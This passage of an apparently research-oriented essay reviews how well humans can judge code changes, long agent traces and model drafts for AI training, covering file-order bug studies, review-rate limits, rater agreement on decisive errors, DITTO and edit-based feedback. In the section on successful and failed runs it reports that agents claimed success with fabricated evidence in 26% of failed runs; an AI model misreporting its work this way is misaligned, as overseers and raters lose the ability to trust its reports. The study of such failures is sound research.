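Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 participants, most of them professional developers, to review a change to five Java files, about 250 lines in all. The participants didn't know that the researchers had planted a bug in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants to separate the effect of a file's position from the effect of its contents.

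In one bug, the code gave a 10% discount only to customers above membership level 2, although the documentation promised it to levels 2 to 4. In the other, a missing instruction made the program calculate the shipping cost for a British address and then increase it again at the rate for unlisted countries.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
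| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for the shipping bug could be. Participants also had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last file for 6.1 minutes.

The figure usually quoted from this experiment, 64%, is easy to misread. Moving the discount bug to the last file reduced the odds of finding it by 64% (from 34:22 to 18:32) and the probability by about 41% (from 61% to 36%). Rahman and colleagues say that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which confuses odds with probability and ignores the weaker result for the second bug.

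Fatigue is only one possible explanation. Participants may have been satisficing, choosing to read the end less carefully, and a review this short leaves little time for tiredness to build up. They don't seem to have stopped after finding one bug, because those who found one were about as likely to find the second as those who didn't. Afterwards, 73% of participants thought position hadn't affected whether they found the discount bug, so asking raters whether they read everything with equal care is unlikely to reveal the problem.

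The experiment supports the idea that order matters, but it can't show how much in a thirty-file change. Each planted bug was visible within a single file, and the researchers minimized connections between files so that participants would have little reason to move back and forth between them. Even so, 30 of the 106 participants found neither bug.

### Where "200 lines an hour" comes from

Teams often limit reviewers to 200 lines of code an hour to prevent careless reading. Such limits go back to formal inspection, a structured process of preparation and meetings that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976 (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). A University of Washington lecture slide, *Inspection rate*, gives a slower pace of 125 statements an hour for preparation and 90 to 125 for the review itself. By its estimate, inspecting 500 statements can take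 40 person-hours.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) tested an existing recommendation to review code at no more than 200 lines an hour. It analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their own time and mistakes. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in the code. This supports slow reading, but a large share of defects still escaped. The programmers were also checking their own work, so they didn't have to learn somebody else's code first.

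A second "200", this one an amount of code, comes from a study of 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear, which made the review software used at Cisco, produced the analysis.

The main evidence for the size limit is that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. This doesn't show that they became worse at finding defects, because people may not give a longer change proportionally more time. The study found that reviewers detect defects at a steady rate, which AgileConnection puts at about 15 an hour, though Conley questioned that finding in a blog post. A reviewer who works at that rate and stops after an hour would find 15 defects in a 300-line change and 15 in a 1,200-line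 change. Defects per thousand lines would fall from 50 to 12.5, even though the reviewer was equally effective throughout.

The study's advice to stop after an hour comes from dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, not from measuring fatigue directly. The article adds that other research supports a limit of 60 to 90 minutes.

Reviewers often exceed the recommended limits on review speed and size. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that people may review consistently and still go faster than recommended. The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large changes could have raised the average.

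At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to review, and two candidates of that size take ten. A rater who chooses between them in half an hour must have relied mostly on something quicker than reading every line, such as test results, a summary or a few files.

### More code, and reviewers who comment less

AI tools have made these limits harder to stay within. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the request, output per developer had nearly doubled. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the additional ones were larger.

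Each reviewer's load also doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company didn't revert a larger share of its changes, and fixes after merging stayed flat.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Developers reported that the volume, size and quality of AI-assisted changes added to their burden and could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Of those who answered a question about their own role, 71% agreed that they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. These are self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited took part.

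Review can become shallower while the revert rate stays flat. One reason is that the number of failures can double without changing the rate. A company that reverts 2% of its changes reverts 20 when it merges 1,000 and 40 when it merges 2,000.

Reverts also capture only some of the problems reviewers should catch. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found made code harder to develop further but didn't stop it from working. If reviewers let more of these defects through, nobody has a reason to revert the change the next week. The problem appears later, when another developer struggles to modify the code. Much of the company's growth came near the end of the study, so such problems had little time to emerge.

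Other explanations are more favourable. Automated review may have caught the bugs that people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer serious ones. Reviewers who approved changes without comment may also have read them carefully and found nothing wrong. The company's figures don't show which of these happened, and the interviews and survey come from a different company. The flat rates are good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weak evidence that lighter review is harmless.

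In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests in public projects with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. However, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. How independent review of agents' work compares with review of people's work therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer, and neither count measures how carefully anyone read the code.

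### Tools that point to the risky parts

If reviewers can't read everything closely, a tool could show them where to look. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues built one at Meta called Spotlight, which they describe in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026). A language model picks out parts of a change that may need attention, and a second pass discards those that fail checks such as whether the stated problem is real. The reviewer sees the few most serious, each with an explanation.

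The developers tested Spotlight on about 300 past changes written with AI assistants. It was 2.4 times as good as Meta's existing AI reviewer on a measure of whether a tool can identify which changes need a comment. But the correct answers came from human reviewers' existing comments, so the test couldn't count bugs that every reviewer had missed. Maddila and colleagues also removed problems that a reviewer couldn't identify from the change alone. The delivery-charge bug would be removed for this reason if checkout.py weren't part of the change.

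This test doesn't measure whether people find more bugs with Spotlight. Highlighting may just shift their attention to the highlighted parts. For example, it might raise the chance of finding a bug from 50% to 70% in those parts and lower it from 50% to 30% elsewhere. Reviewers would then find more bugs overall only if more than half of the bugs were in the highlighted parts. Researchers could check this by planting bugs inside and outside them.

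Another approach is to give the reviewer a written critique. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. In OpenAI's tests, it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports. The code was mostly short, so these results don't show how well critiques work on changes across dozens of files.

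More recent evidence on whether AI helps reviewers is mixed. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't. That could mean the tools save little effort overall, or that the busiest reviewers are the most likely to adopt them.

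At Cisco, authors annotated their code for reviewers in about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found almost no defects in those cases. The authors might have corrected their own mistakes while explaining the code, or their notes might have persuaded reviewers not to look further. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and favoured self-correction as the explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and considered other parts of the program. An AI-written explanation may not have the same benefit, since a model can describe what its code should do without checking that the code does it. With records of how an agent produced the code, reviewers can check more, but they also have more to read.

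### From one change to a choice between two

None of these studies asked people to choose between two long code changes, but the file-order experiment suggests how such a choice could go wrong. Suppose two candidates contain the same discount bug, candidate A in its first file and candidate B in its last. If raters find the bugs as often as Fregnan's participants did, and finding one doesn't affect finding the other, they will notice only A's bug 39% of the time and only B's 14% of the time. In the remaining 47% of cases, they will notice both or neither and have to guess.

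Candidate B would then win about 62% of comparisons, although the two are equally faulty. Under the usual reward-model formula, B's reward would be about half a point higher because its bug is where fewer people look. Showing each rater the files in a different order would spread the missed bugs more evenly, but it could also separate files that make sense only together.

These studies also don't compare how long it takes to write a fix with how long it takes to review one. He and colleagues recorded how long pull requests took from the first saved edit to merging, and from the first human review to merging. Both periods include time when nobody was working on the change. The Personal Software Process logs record coding and review separately, but the developers were reviewing programs they had just written. For a fair comparison, researchers would time one group of developers writing a fix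 and another choosing between two finished fixes for the same bug, then test how often each group ended up with working code.

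## Agent traces: finding the step that went wrong

An agent trace shows the finished edits that a code reviewer would see, along with the files the agent opened, the commands that failed and the plans it dropped. If the run failed, a rater can search the trace for the step that caused the failure. A developer can then correct that step in training instead of penalizing the whole run.

People often disagree about which step in an agent trace went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two people who searched the same long trace picked the same step only 40.3% of the time. Other studies report much higher agreement, but their traces were mostly shorter or their raters had more help, sometimes including answers drafted by a language model.

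### A mistake that stays hidden

Suppose a library asks an agent to email every member whose card expires in June. The agent has a planner that gives instructions, a worker that carries them out and a checker that reviews the work. Dates in the library's file are written with the day first, then the month.

| Step | Role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the worker to find the members and email them |
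| 2 | Worker | Opens the first ten rows of the file, which include the date 06/07/2026 |
| 3 | Worker | Assumes the month comes first and selects every date that begins with 06 |
| 4 | Worker | Misspells a column name and gets an error message |
| 5 | Worker | Corrects the name and saves a list of 212 members |
| 6–18 | Worker | Writes the email and fills in names and addresses |
| 19 | Checker | Confirms that every date on the list begins with 06 |
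| 20 | Worker | Sends 212 emails |
| 21 | Worker | Receives a complaint from a member whose card expires on 6 July |

Row 40 of the file contains the date 25/06/2026, which can only mean 25 June, but the worker never looked at it.

To judge the result, a rater only has to check whether the right members got the email. This check requires a correct list of members but not the trace, and software could do it.

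Judging the process means deciding whether each step was sound. Step 5 repairs the mistake in step 4, but no later step repairs the one in step 3. Step 19 is a poor check because it tests whether the list matches the worker's assumption, not whether the assumption is true.

The decisive error is the one step that made the run fail. A common test is whether correcting a step would have let the rest of the run succeed. Several steps can pass this test. Correcting step 3 would have saved this run, and so would a better check at step 19. Researchers therefore usually ask for the earliest such step.

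Careful raters could still disagree. One might blame step 2, since ten rows were too few to establish the date format, and another might blame the checker for missing the problem. Under the rules of LongRCA Bench, raters choose the step that introduced the error, even if a check missed it, so the answer is step 3. If the planner had told the worker to read the first number as the month, the answer would be step 1, because the worker would only have followed the instruction.

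### Successful runs with faulty steps

An agent can reach the correct answer through a faulty process. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinating model sent questions to two workers and arrived at the correct answer, Bill McCutcheon. One worker spent eight search cycles on famous actors unrelated to the answer. The other had to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, and it answered "yes" even though its reasoning described him as a software engineer.

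Errors are common even in successful runs. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about 22% of the steps in solved programming tasks were ineffective, compared with 40% in unsolved ones.

Raters therefore need to know whether they are judging the result or the process. If one agent finishes a task in 10 clean steps and another takes 40 steps with several recoveries, a rater judging only the result will call it a tie, while one judging the process will probably choose the shorter run. Even if both had read every step, they would disagree because the instructions didn't specify which to judge. Marking down every error also penalises agents that notice and fix their mistakes. In 92% of runs, successful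 agents in the command-line study responded to at least one sign of error while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% for failed agents.

Raters who judge only the result can also be wrong if they rely on the agent's closing message. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence.

When a failure becomes visible, its cause may be many steps earlier. In the failed command-line runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign at about step 16. In one run, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

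### How often raters picked the same step

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs from five existing tests of agents, which cover programming, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. The traces average 156 steps, and the decisive error comes a median of 48 steps before the end. Working independently, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science examined the task, the trace and the test's result, then named the responsible role and the decisive step and explained their choice. A language model summarized the events in the trace to help them navigate it, but didn't assess what caused the failure.

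One run shows how hard it can be to find the step that went wrong. The agent had to plan a three-day trip for one traveller within $1,200. At step 72 it received a list of lodgings whose prices weren't labelled as per night or for the whole stay. From steps 73 to 77 it recorded five lodgings as if each price covered both nights, including one at $317 that it later chose. The verifier approved the budget. Near the end, the manager corrected a $100 arithmetic mistake in the food and activities budget but didn't correct the lodging price. The final plan appeared at step 220. Under the test's rules the prices were per night, so two nights cost $634, and adding $596 for flights already put the trip over budget.

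The official answer is step 73, because the misreading starts there, although step 74 is where the agent recorded the lodging it eventually chose. A rater who picked step 74 would have understood the failure equally well but wouldn't match the official answer. A rater who didn't know that the prices were nightly might miss the error. The test result also makes the search harder, because the test reported violations of common sense and never ran the budget check. A rater who started from those violations could reasonably pick a different step.

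Two or more annotators labelled 294 of the traces, which gives 310 pairs of answers. They named the same role in 66.1% of pairs.

| | All pairs | Pairs that blamed the same role | Pairs that blamed different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 310 | 205 | 105 |
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
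| Median gap | 5 steps | 0 steps | 42 steps |

Near misses, such as step 73 versus step 74, explain only a small part of the disagreement. Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, 31 chose steps within five of each other. Most of the others probably had different explanations of the failure.

If each trace has one correct answer and annotators of similar skill work independently, 40.3% agreement means they found it at most about 63% of the time on average (0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.40). The figure would be lower if some pairs agreed on the same wrong step. On the same traces, the best automatic method in the study matched a randomly chosen annotator 23.5% of the time, considerably less often than annotators matched each other.

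Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because a failure can have more than one defensible cause. Zhang and colleagues had two experts settle the disagreements, but they mention another benchmark, MP-Bench, that allows for several plausible failure steps.

Training may improve agreement. In a calibration round on 100 traces, annotators chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs and the same role in 53.7%. The researchers then refined how annotators searched the traces and recorded evidence, without changing the definition of a decisive error. Agreement rose on later traces, but those traces may also have been easier, so training may not account for the whole rise.

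Of the 1,041 full-scale traces, 747 had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed. The researchers did re-examine every trace and excluded 60 of 1,200 for problems such as unresolved ambiguity.

### Why other studies report higher agreement

When raters choose one step from a long trace, kappa is close to raw agreement because two people would rarely pick the same step by chance. The 40.3% agreement in LongRCA Bench therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40.

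*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.538 for a different task, in which three annotators marked every step that contained an error in 50 failed traces averaging 27 steps. They were judging the process and didn't have to decide which error mattered most. Chance agreement is also much higher on this task because most steps are sound, so the kappa can't show whether the task is easier than finding the decisive step.

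The annotators unanimously identified 381 errors, or 7.6 per trace, so a rater looking for the decisive error has to rule out several others. Of the 331 errors that weren't decisive, the agent later repaired 61.9%, and 6.6% remained but had no effect. The rest persisted to the end. These percentages are approximate at best, because kappa for classifying the consequences was only 0.378. Qi and colleagues write that they kept only unanimous classifications, yet their counts include all 331 errors, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement.

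In a customer-service run from their larger collection, a traveller wanted to change a flight booking and, if the cost stayed within $200, upgrade to business class. At step 13 the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy required the same class on both flights. Payments then failed repeatedly until the agent handed the traveller over to a person. The annotators chose step 25 as the decisive error. Correcting the insurance fee would still have left the impossible upgrade in place.

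*CodeTracer* reports a kappa of 0.73 for the decisive step, based on a random 15% of its traces that two people labelled independently. Several features of the study could have raised agreement:

- The researchers did the labelling themselves, so they knew the definitions well.
- They started from the failing test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem.
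- They had the reference solution and could run commands in the agent's environment to settle doubts.
- Each annotator studied all 15 runs of a task by different combinations of model and software, and so learned the task thoroughly.

The traces were also shorter, averaging about 20 to 44 steps depending on the software. The study doesn't show how much each factor contributed, but any project could copy the backward search and provide a reference solution where one exists.

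| Study | What raters had to find | Typical trace | Main help | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Decisive step | 156 steps | Model-written summaries | 40.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | Every error | 27 steps | Rules requiring cited evidence | Kappa 0.538 |
| Qi and colleagues | Decisive step in customer service | 29 steps | Failure details and three model drafts | Kappa 0.91 |
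| Qi and colleagues | Decisive step in programming | 120 steps | Failure details and three model drafts | Kappa 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues | Decisive step | 20–44 steps | Reference solution and working environment | Kappa 0.73 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Timing and cause of failure | 42 steps | One model draft | Kappa 0.78–0.94 |

The 0.67 for programming leaves out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label 110 programming traces but kept only the 86 on which at least two chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on those 86, on average. No two annotators agreed on the other 24, so the figure for all 110 traces is about 52%. That is still higher than in LongRCA Bench, but these annotators also had details of the failing tests and three suggested answers.

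### Whether model drafts help or anchor raters

The command-line study covered more than 63,000 steps, so Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and cite evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed each failed trace and finalised every label. Their kappa was 0.83 for the cause of the decisive error and at least 0.94 for the timing of three events: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

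The 0.94 is a weighted kappa, so it isn't comparable with exact agreement on a step. With the common weights based on squared distance, and raters whose answers have the same average and spread, the formula is:

weighted kappa = 1 − d² / (2 × s²)

Here d is the typical gap between the two raters' answers, and s is the standard deviation of the answers across traces. If s is 15 steps and the raters always differ by five, weighted kappa is 1 − 25/450, or about 0.94, even though they never choose the same step. These numbers are only an illustration, and the raters in the study may have agreed much more closely.

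A shared draft can also raise agreement whether or not it improves the labels. It may lead both raters to evidence they would have overlooked, or it may anchor them, so that both accept a plausible answer they wouldn't have reached on their own. Both effects raise kappa, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison with raters who worked without a draft, so we can't tell the two effects apart from their figures.

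Qi and colleagues looked for anchoring in their own data by counting how often each of three models' drafts matched the final label. The match rate ranged from 53% to 77% on customer-service traces and from 31% to 56% on programming traces, so the annotators did not simply adopt one model's answers. But they saw all three drafts, and every final label could still have matched at least one of them.

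The same models did much worse when Qi and colleagues later tested them without the failure details. GPT-5.4's drafts had matched 55.8% of the final labels on programming traces, but its answers in the later test matched only 10.5%. Much of this gap is probably because the model knew which tests had failed when it wrote the drafts. Anchoring could also explain some of it, because the annotators had seen the drafts but not the later answers.

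To measure anchoring, researchers need traces with a known decisive error. They could give each rater some traces without a draft, some with a correct draft and some with a plausible but wrong one. Suppose raters find the error 60% of the time without a draft and 85% of the time with a correct one. If they find it 60% of the time with a wrong draft, wrong drafts do no harm. If they find it only 30% of the time, they are relying on the draft too much, and drafts would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 55% of them were correct.

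Researchers can insert a mistake into a run so that they know which step went wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the benchmark *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 traces with such mistakes, but the traces average only 7.5 steps. Testing for anchoring in long traces would require much longer runs, and someone would have to check that the agent didn't repair the inserted mistake.

A simpler precaution is to have raters record their own answer before they see the draft. Annotrace, the labelling tool that Huang and colleagues built, has the model answer first instead. It records whether each answer came from a person or a model, so researchers can at least count how many suggestions a rater left unchanged. Its developers report a kappa of 0.82, but that measures agreement between two models on 22 answers, not between people.

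### Annotation time and choices between two traces

Labelling a trace for LongRCA Bench typically took 30 to 40 minutes. At 35 minutes each, the 1,343 full-scale annotations come to nearly 800 hours, but the annotators still can't have read everything closely. Most of the traces come from the travel-planning test, and the middle third of those by length have about 130,000 to 186,000 characters each. At six characters per word, including the space, a trace of 150,000 characters has 25,000 words. Finishing it in 35 minutes would mean reading over 700 words a minute. At the pace in the mouse-tracking study, it would take more than two hours.

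The annotators must therefore have skimmed, or used the summaries to decide where to look. That can be sensible, since a trace may contain long stretches of tool output unrelated to the failure. But if a summary leaves out the decisive step, an annotator who relies on it may never look at that step.

None of these five studies asked people to choose between two whole traces, so they provide no direct evidence of how long such a comparison takes or how often two raters would agree. *CodeTracer* came closest, because each annotator had 15 runs of the same task, but the researchers didn't ask them which run was better.

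Some of these choices should be easy. If only one agent completed the task, raters can usually choose by the result. Choosing between two failed runs can also be easy. In the library example, a rater would probably prefer an agent that stopped to ask about the date format over one that emailed 212 people, many by mistake. The rater wouldn't need to find the step where either run went wrong.

When the rater does need to diagnose both runs, the two traces would take 60 to 80 minutes at the pace of LongRCA Bench, minus any time saved by reading the task only once. If a rater finds the decisive step in 63% of traces, they would find it in both only about 40% of the time. They might still choose the better run, but their reasons would often be wrong for at least one of the two.

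These studies also don't report how long people would take to do the agents' tasks. In GDPval, doing a task took much longer than comparing the results, but the graders saw only the finished work, not the steps that led to it. Whether doing a task takes longer than finding the error in an agent's trace probably depends on the task. A travel agent who knows that the prices are nightly might plan the three-day trip faster than a rater can trace the pricing error through 220 steps, while fixing a bug in an unfamiliar program could take far longer than finding out why an agent's attempt failed.

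## Writing and editing in place of comparing

A rater who can't find the step that ruined an agent's run may still know how to do the task. The rater can record that knowledge directly by writing the answer or correcting a draft. Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019 that developers ask for corrections when comparisons are ambiguous, but they didn't test the idea.

Later projects have trained models on people's writing and edits, mostly using short texts. In the most direct test, a model learned more from four emails written by one person than from 500 comparisons made by the same person. The result comes from a single volunteer, though, and from a task where nobody could write better than the volunteer.

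### How a few demonstrations become thousands of pairs

In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) present DITTO, a method for adapting a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO assumes that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes for the same task, so any model output can be used as the worse text in a pair without anyone having to compare the two.

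1. The developer briefly fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations, which gives version 0.
2. Version 0 writes ten texts for each of the demonstrated tasks.
3. Software pairs these texts with the demonstrations, and training on the pairs gives version 1.
4. Version 1 writes ten new texts per task, and the cycle repeats.

DITTO also assumes that the model improves each time, so it ranks the person's text first, then the latest version's texts, and so on down to version 0. Each training batch mixes three kinds of pair from this ranking:

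| Share of batch | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | The person's text | A text by the current version |
| 20% | The person's text | A text by an earlier version |
| 10% | A text by a later version | A text by an earlier version |

With seven demonstrations and four rounds of ten texts each, there are 280 possible pairs in which the person's text wins and 4,200 in which one version's text beats another's. Training uses about 960 of these pairs. They contain much less information than 960 separate human judgments because the same seven texts win most of them.

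DITTO learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO calculates a text's score from the language model itself:

score = α × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under version 0)

Here α is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from version 0. The usual formula then converts the scores into the probability that one text beats another. Training makes the model more likely to produce the winners and less likely to produce the losers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only makes the winners more likely.

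DITTO depends heavily on fresh texts from each version of the model. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the losing texts at the start, its win rate in one set of tests fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Removing the pairs that ranked the person's text above an earlier version's reduced it to 63.6%, and removing the pairs that ranked one version's text above another's reduced it only to 68.1%. The assumption that the model improves steadily didn't always hold, as performance dipped slightly in the second round.

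The method can make models worse at programming. One adapted model's success rate on a programming test fell from 31% to 13%, and some models replied that they had no idea how to write code. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by sending programming questions to the original model.

### Sixteen people's emails

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning won 65%.

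GPT-4's verdicts are uncertain evidence of style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the newer GPT-4.1 on a similar task. GPT-4.1 picked the right author 81% of the time when two people had written the texts. When a model had written both texts, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without, GPT-4.1 identified the version written with the sample only 68% of the time. Some of those errors may have occurred because the writing model failed to imitate the sample, rather than because GPT-4.1 misjudged the style.

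The user study is more convincing because people judged emails written in their own style. Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students, and paid them $30 an hour. Each participant chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and supplied two demonstrations for each of two tasks. They could edit or ignore the drafts GPT-4 gave them.

Five methods then generated an email for each of the other two tasks. Participants compared every pair of emails without knowing which method had produced each one. Each participant made 20 comparisons, for a total of 320.

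| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the four demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its instructions | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the participant had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27.3% |

DITTO used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, so its success isn't due to a stronger model. Participants also got slightly better results by providing examples than by describing what they wanted. But each method produced only 32 emails, and each email appeared in four comparisons, so one unusually good or bad email could affect several results.

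### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues tested demonstrations against comparisons. One author wrote four short emails, two about a lab ice cream outing and two about a cancelled seminar, and then compared 500 pairs of model outputs. The team used DITTO to train one model on the four emails and DPO to train others on up to 500 of the comparisons.

Even 500 comparisons between texts from the original Mistral model brought no improvement relative to DITTO. Comparisons between texts from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations gave better results, but it would still have taken more than 500 of them to match DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are at least ten times as sample-efficient for an individual. By number of labels, the gap in this test is more than 125 to 1.

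The paper doesn't report how long either kind of label took. For emails this may not matter much, because writing one would have to take over 125 times as long as comparing two before the advantage disappeared. The win rates are a larger source of uncertainty. Each came from only 20 pairs of outputs, so two equally good models could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The paper also doesn't say whether a person or GPT-4 judged the pairs.

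The gap probably exists because raters making comparisons can only choose between outputs the model has already written. In one demonstration, the writer invited colleagues for "EYE SCREAM". If the original model only writes polite, conventional emails, choosing the better of two will never give it an example of that joke. Comparisons should be more useful when the model sometimes writes what the rater wants.

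The training methods also differed. DITTO generated new losing texts as the model changed, while the comparisons came from a fixed set. Since DITTO did much worse without new texts, part of its advantage may come from the training procedure rather than the demonstrations. A fairer test would also collect new comparisons after each round.

Additional demonstrations soon helped less. On the static tests, the first few improved performance by about 12% over a single demonstration, but seven improved it by only about 15%. In OpenAI's book project, comparisons also became more useful per label after thousands of demonstrations. So although four good demonstrations beat 500 comparisons, another four might not.

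### Edits at Meta and NVIDIA

An edit can add to a comparison instead of replacing it. In the library example, a rater could choose A and then add the missing information about fines. This ranks the edited answer above the original A, and the original A above B. The optional corrections for image tasks in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* make such a ranking possible. The two versions of A differ only in what they say about fines, so this pair gives much more precise information about what the rater valued than the choice between A and B does.

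Edits are also useful when two candidates are equally good, because a rater who can't choose between them may still see how to improve one. Meta collected over a million comparisons for an earlier model, and according to *Llama 2* (2023), the share in which raters saw little or no difference rose sharply as the model improved.

NVIDIA collected edits on a larger scale for *HelpSteer3*, with over 7,000 annotators across the project. For each request, three to five people read two responses and wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each. A separate group then edited responses to address the feedback. They skipped responses that most reviewers had called perfectly helpful, because there was little to improve, and those that most had called not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The final collection has 14,461 edited responses.

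Some early editors ignored the feedback and changed what they personally disliked. These edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. The researchers note that deleting text is easier than writing it, so the cuts look like satisficing. In a long report, an editor could avoid an hour of checking by cutting a difficult section.

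NVIDIA used these failures as training data by pairing good edits with bad edits of the same response and marking the good ones as preferred. It also used exact copies of the draft as rejected examples, because a model trained on the edits often returned the draft unchanged. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to copy as a shortcut. Human editors keep most of the opening words, so a model that copies them predicts most of the edited text correctly.

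Edits can also introduce length bias. NVIDIA's editors made programming answers 35% longer on average, probably often by adding explanations or handling unusual cases, but made answers to general questions only 2% longer. A reward model trained to prefer the edited programming answers to their drafts might learn to score answers higher for being longer.

NVIDIA trained separate models to give feedback and to edit. By generating many drafts, comments and edits for each question, its system scored 92.7 on the Arena Hard test in March 2025, just above the 92.3 of DeepSeek's R1. This shows that a model can learn to revise usefully from human edits. It doesn't show that edits are a better use of money than comparisons, and it is limited evidence about long outputs because the original responses averaged only about 270 words.

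Meta's Llama 3 researchers considered it mostly impractical to have people write training examples for long documents, because reading them was tedious and slow. They relied mainly on an earlier Llama model to write the examples from sections of up to 8,000 tokens. For the later preference training they used only short texts, and saw no harm to performance on long ones if the fine-tuned model already handled those well. Replacing comparisons with demonstrations wouldn't have solved their problem, because people would still have had to read the documents.

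### Errors the editor doesn't notice

Editors can only correct errors they find, and asking participants in the file-order experiment to edit the code instead of reviewing it wouldn't necessarily have made the planted bugs easier to find.

How much harm a missed error does depends on how the developer uses the edit. Suppose a rater corrects the closing time in candidate B but doesn't notice that the reopening time is missing:

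"The library closes at 3 p.m. on Friday for repairs and will waive fines on books due on Saturday."

If the developer uses this sentence as a demonstration, the model learns to leave out the reopening time. If the developer pairs it with the original B, the reward model learns little or nothing about the omission, because both versions lack the time. But if the developer marks it as the winner over candidate A, which includes the time, the reward model may learn that leaving it out is acceptable. Pairing an edit with its own draft is therefore the safest of the three uses when editors miss things.

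An advantage of NVIDIA's method is that several reviewers are more likely than one to find an error. However, NVIDIA kept only the feedback from the three reviewers whose overall verdicts agreed most, because outliers in its early data tended to be mistaken. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the same filter for comparisons.

This filter could be harmful with long outputs, where the outlier may be the only person who reached the decisive error. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of finding an error on page 30, at least one will find it 67% of the time. But if those who find it mark the report down and the others all give it the same high rating, the three who agree most will include someone who found the error only when at least three people did, about 6% of the time. A developer could avoid this by asking another rater to check the outlier's specific complaint before discarding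 it.

Unlike a comparison, which produces only a verdict, an edit at least leaves a record of what the editor found. If a developer plants ten errors in a report and the editor fixes four, the developer knows which six the editor missed and whether they were near the end.

### How a draft influences its editor

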